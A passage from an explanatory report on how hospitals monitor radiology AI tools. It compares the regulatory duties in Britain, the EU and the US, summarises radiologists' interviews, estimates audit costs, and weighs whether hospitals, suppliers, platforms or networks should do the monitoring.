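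| United States | A general ban on discrimination by federally funded providers | The FDA's requirements | ACR's ARCH-AI programme and guidance from the Joint Commission |

### Great Britain

The inventory duty comes from *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, which took effect on 1 October 2024. They widened the legal definition of "equipment" to include software that directly helps staff interpret an examination. For each program, the employer must record the company, the brand name, the current version, and the years it first installed the program and the current version. AI for MRI or ultrasound isn't covered because those scans don't use ionising radiation, but the Royal College of Radiologists suggests listing it anyway.

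The same regulations require employers to have procedures for acting on the results of clinical audits, but don't specify how often to audit an AI tool or how accurate it has to be. The Society of Radiographers (SoR) concludes from the new definitions that software can assist the person interpreting the images but cannot take that person's legal role.

The College's guidance of March 2026 is more practical and has four steps: make the inventory, decide what to monitor, collect the data, and act when something goes wrong. The College says each department should name one person who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director. It also lists questions for suppliers, such as whether they test performance again after an update and whether they tell all their customers about incidents at other hospitals. The guidance is advisory, but the College says that DCB0160,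 an NHS standard on the clinical risks of health IT, requires providers to satisfy themselves that a supplier has a proper surveillance system.

The College's guidance wrongly gives 1 October 2024 as the start of manufacturers' stronger surveillance duties, probably through confusion with the radiation rules. According to the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and devices, ministers made *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* on 16 December 2024, and the regulations took effect on 16 June 2025. The duties cover only devices that manufacturers put on the market or into service from that June onwards, so a hospital that relied on the College's date could expect too much from the supplier of a slightly older tool.

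Under the surveillance regulations, a manufacturer must have a plan for collecting complaints, user feedback and reports of incidents, and a statistical method for detecting a significant rise in incidents. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days if the incident involves a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days if it poses a serious threat to public health.

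An "incident" can be a wrong diagnostic result that informs treatment, or a deterioration in the device's performance when staff use it according to the instructions. This definition seems to cover a gradual loss of accuracy, which is hard to report as an adverse event in the United States. But if a hospital uses a tool meant for adults on children, against the instructions, it may not be able to treat a resulting failure as a fault in the device.

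The deadlines also depend on hospitals. The 15 days start when the manufacturer learns of the incident, and if no hospital audits the tool, the manufacturer may never hear about the clots the tool misses. The manufacturer must give its surveillance plan to the government within three working days of a request, but it has no such duty to hospitals, which can only ask for the plan or make access to it a condition of the purchase.

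### The European Union

The EU's AI Act will place duties directly on hospitals, as "deployers" of AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use, provide competent human oversight, manage the input data, monitor the system's operation, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. The law firm CMS includes medical devices among the products with high-risk AI.

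None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include tools in publicly run hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital could install a tool in 2027 and use it for years without coming under Article 26.

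The legal minimum of six months of logs may also be too little for an audit. In the earlier example of a hospital with 20 diseased patients a month, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% took 13 months. Interval cancers can take a year or more to appear, and by then a hospital that kept only the minimum would have deleted the AI's results.

Under the Omnibus, deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could cause harm or discrimination. They don't have to look for such bias, but a hospital that wants to compare flag rates between ethnic groups has a clearer legal basis.

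The rules could change again before 2028. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements where medical device law already gives equal protection. The text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu confines this power to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it doesn't affect deployers' duties in Article 26. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would separately reform device law and amend the list of product laws in the AI Act. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee supported removing overlaps between device law and the AI Act, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.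 This negotiating position is not yet law.

European hospitals can get practical advice from a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, including the European Society of Radiology. According to Chow and colleagues' summary, the societies prefer continuous monitoring and recommend re-evaluating every AI model in clinical use at least once a year. After a year, the example hospital would have enough diseased patients to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, but not quite enough to detect a fall to 85%.

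### The United States

American hospitals have a lot of advice on monitoring AI but few specific duties. The closest to a general legal duty is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which Chow and colleagues cite. It prohibits healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. This gives a hospital a reason to check whether its AI works worse for some groups than for others, though Section 1557 isn't a monitoring rule.

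The FDA regulates manufacturers and does not supervise how each hospital uses a device. In September 2025, it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but the request created no new obligations. The same month, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance that includes local checks and continuing monitoring of AI tools.

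ACR's ARCH-AI programme is specific to radiology. Awais and Rehman describe it as a quality assurance framework for how a department acquires, uses, maintains and monitors imaging AI. They also cite a 2025 road map towards formal ACR accreditation. Accreditation would give hospitals a stronger incentive than advice does, particularly if insurers or regulators came to expect it.

Breast imaging offers a precedent in the Mammography Quality Standards Act, which requires continuing checks of a centre's equipment, staff and image quality. Chow and colleagues suggest that frameworks like this could be a blueprint for other radiology AI. Hospitals currently have less guidance for monitoring AI than mammography centres, which know which tests they have to pass. Published AI standards, Chow and colleagues point out, often don't cover how to monitor a model in a working department.

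### What radiologists told interviewers

Chow and colleagues give the most detailed account of why hospitals do so little monitoring. They approached 36 radiologists who had experience of AI or an interest in it, and 16 agreed to be interviewed, ten in Europe and six in the United States. The interviews took place between April and June 2024, when most of the radiologists' AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use.

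Departments most often compared AI results with radiology reports by hand, and few used automated or statistical methods. The biggest obstacles were a lack of resources and uncertainty about how to build a process that would work for many tools. Radiologists also described incomplete data on patients' backgrounds, slow approval for sharing data with suppliers, and colleagues who didn't record AI errors because it added to their work. Some suppliers could not meaningfully monitor their own product, or could not explain how to do it.

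Participants disagreed about who is responsible for local monitoring. One view was that radiologists are, because they have a duty of care to the patient, and another was that radiologists share the responsibility with the supplier. Participants also asked whether suppliers should compensate hospitals that spend a lot of effort collecting performance data for them.

Interviews with sixteen enthusiasts can't show how common any of this is, and ordinary departments may well do less. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the participants, which could have made some of them more polite about suppliers. A larger survey from 2022, which Chow and colleagues cite, is consistent with the interviews, as 58.4% of its 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's diagnoses with the radiologists'. Both sets of answers are more than two years old, and monitoring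 has probably spread since, at least at large centres like the Mayo Clinic.

### Can checking use up the time the AI saves?

Published figures on the cost of monitoring are scarce. The College acknowledges that monitoring requires infrastructure, expertise and funding, but doesn't estimate how much. It also warns that monitoring should not cancel out AI's productivity gains, and recommends lighter checks for lower-risk tools.

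The earlier pneumothorax audit, with 10,000 X-rays and 230 discrepancies, can give a rough idea of the radiologists' time. Suppose the AI saves 30 seconds per X-ray, or 83 hours in total. Suppose also that each discrepancy takes three minutes to review and each agreed negative takes two minutes to re-read.

| Extent of the audit | Radiologists' time | Share of the time saved | Lower limit on sensitivity if re-reading finds no misses |
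|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies only | 11.5 hours | 14% | Unknown |
| Discrepancies and 500 agreed negatives | 28 hours | 34% | 72% |
| Discrepancies and 3,000 agreed negatives | 111.5 hours | 134% | 89% |

The objection holds only for the most thorough audit, which takes more time than the AI saves. A hospital could do that audit once every three years and rely on quicker checks in between. The audit would then take an average of 45% of the time the AI saves each year, but a fault could go unnoticed for longer.

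Time saved is also the wrong measure for a tool meant to find disease that radiologists miss, but it is a fair one for a tool bought only to save time. If even a modest audit of such a tool would take longer than the tool saves, it makes sense to reconsider the tool. Without the audit, the hospital would still save time but wouldn't know how many diagnoses the tool was causing it to miss.

Auditing 15 tools at 28 hours each would take 420 hours, about a quarter of one radiologist's working year. Software, IT support and meetings would add to this. Awais and Rehman suggest starting with a radiologist who champions the work, someone from IT or informatics, a medical physicist, a quality and safety lead, and a contact at the vendor. A one-hour monthly meeting of these five people would take 60 hours of staff time a year. That is four hours per tool at a large hospital with 15 tools, but 30 hours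 per tool at a small hospital with two, where each tool would serve far fewer patients.

Awais and Rehman also propose a minimum set of checks for hospitals without data scientists. Before installation, the department tests the tool on a representative set of local examinations and breaks down the results by scanner, protocol and care setting. After installation, it tracks the number of alerts, how often radiologists override them, discordant cases, changes of scanner or protocol, and unexpected failures. Much of this requires only counting, so even a small department could probably afford it. These checks would catch a broken routing rule or a surge in false alarms, but they would be poor at detecting missed disease.

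### Should the hospital, the supplier, a platform or a network do the work?

The main argument for leaving monitoring to hospitals is that they have access to the reports, pathology results and scanner records. But the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed lacked both the time and a clear method for monitoring, and a small hospital may need years to see enough patients with the disease to check the AI.

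Hospitals aren't neutral either. A radiologist who persuaded management to buy a tool may be reluctant to conclude that it doesn't work, and the champion on Awais and Rehman's team could easily be that radiologist. It would be safer if someone else judged the disputed cases and the team agreed on its limits before seeing any results.

Suppliers could do much of the work more cheaply than hospitals. A company needs to build a monitoring system only once for all its customers. It has the software's scores, knows how the software works, and must already monitor its products by law. Large studies of bias are also more realistic for a company than for one department, and the College says manufacturers normally do them. But the supplier would be assessing its own product, with a sale at stake each time a contract comes up for renewal. It also lacks the patients' diagnoses unless the hospital provides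 them, and approval for this can be slow.

Hospitals can manage some of that conflict by contract. A hospital can require the supplier to provide the AI's scores as well as its flags, announce every update in advance, and keep the old version available for comparison. The hospital or someone independent would then calculate the accuracy. Paying hospitals for performance data, as some radiologists suggested, would help with the staffing problem, but the payment should not depend on how well the AI performs.

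Many hospitals now run several vendors' tools through one platform, which sits between the PACS and the AI. The platform is well suited to monitoring because it can log every tool's runs in the same format. The College notes that a platform may provide the dashboards, audit trails and incident logs. But it advises hospitals with several vendors to settle who produces the surveillance data, since each vendor could assume that another is doing it.

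A platform company is more independent than the AI's manufacturer, but it still earns money when hospitals use AI. The platform's routing rule may also cause a failure, so the hospital needs its own count of examinations from the PACS.

A regional network of hospitals could employ a statistician and a data engineer, whom no small hospital could afford on its own. Chow and colleagues recommend networks for this reason, and the College expects regional platforms to make larger audits practical. Radiologists at one hospital could also re-read another's examinations, which would reduce the conflict of interest. The main difficulty is that member hospitals may have different AI policies and priorities.

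Pooled results can hide a fall in sensitivity at one hospital as well as a rise in its flag rate. Suppose five hospitals each see 20 diseased patients a month, and the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at one of them. The network average falls only to 88%. By the audit section's formula, detecting that smaller fall takes about 1,470 diseased patients, or nearly 15 months at 100 a month. The affected hospital could detect the fall from its own results in three and a half months.

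A network of hospitals should share staff, software and methods but keep each hospital's results separate. It can still pool data to answer questions about the product, such as whether a new version is less accurate everywhere. The Coalition for Health AI has proposed a network of assurance laboratories to evaluate models. These laboratories could also answer such questions, but they can't test a hospital's routing rules or how its radiologists respond to a flag.

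It is probably best for the network to do the statistics, the supplier to explain and repair its product, and the platform to keep the logs. The hospital should remain responsible for the result, because it is the only one of the four that can see the whole route from the scanner to the patient's treatment. It also has to be able to act quickly. If only the supplier or a regional committee could switch off a tool that was missing bleeds, the radiologists on duty would have to keep working with it until one of them acted. Awais and Rehman recommend deciding in advance who owns each tool locally, who reviews its performance and who can pause it.

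Hospitals also need to know which repairs they are allowed to make. Awais and Rehman distinguish between testing a tool locally, which every hospital should do, and changing it. A hospital may be able to adjust the tool's threshold if the product and the hospital's own rules allow it. Retraining or modifying the model will almost always require the supplier's involvement and a regulatory review. A hospital can be responsible for finding a fault that only the supplier can legally fix, which is a good reason to agree on response times before buying the tool.
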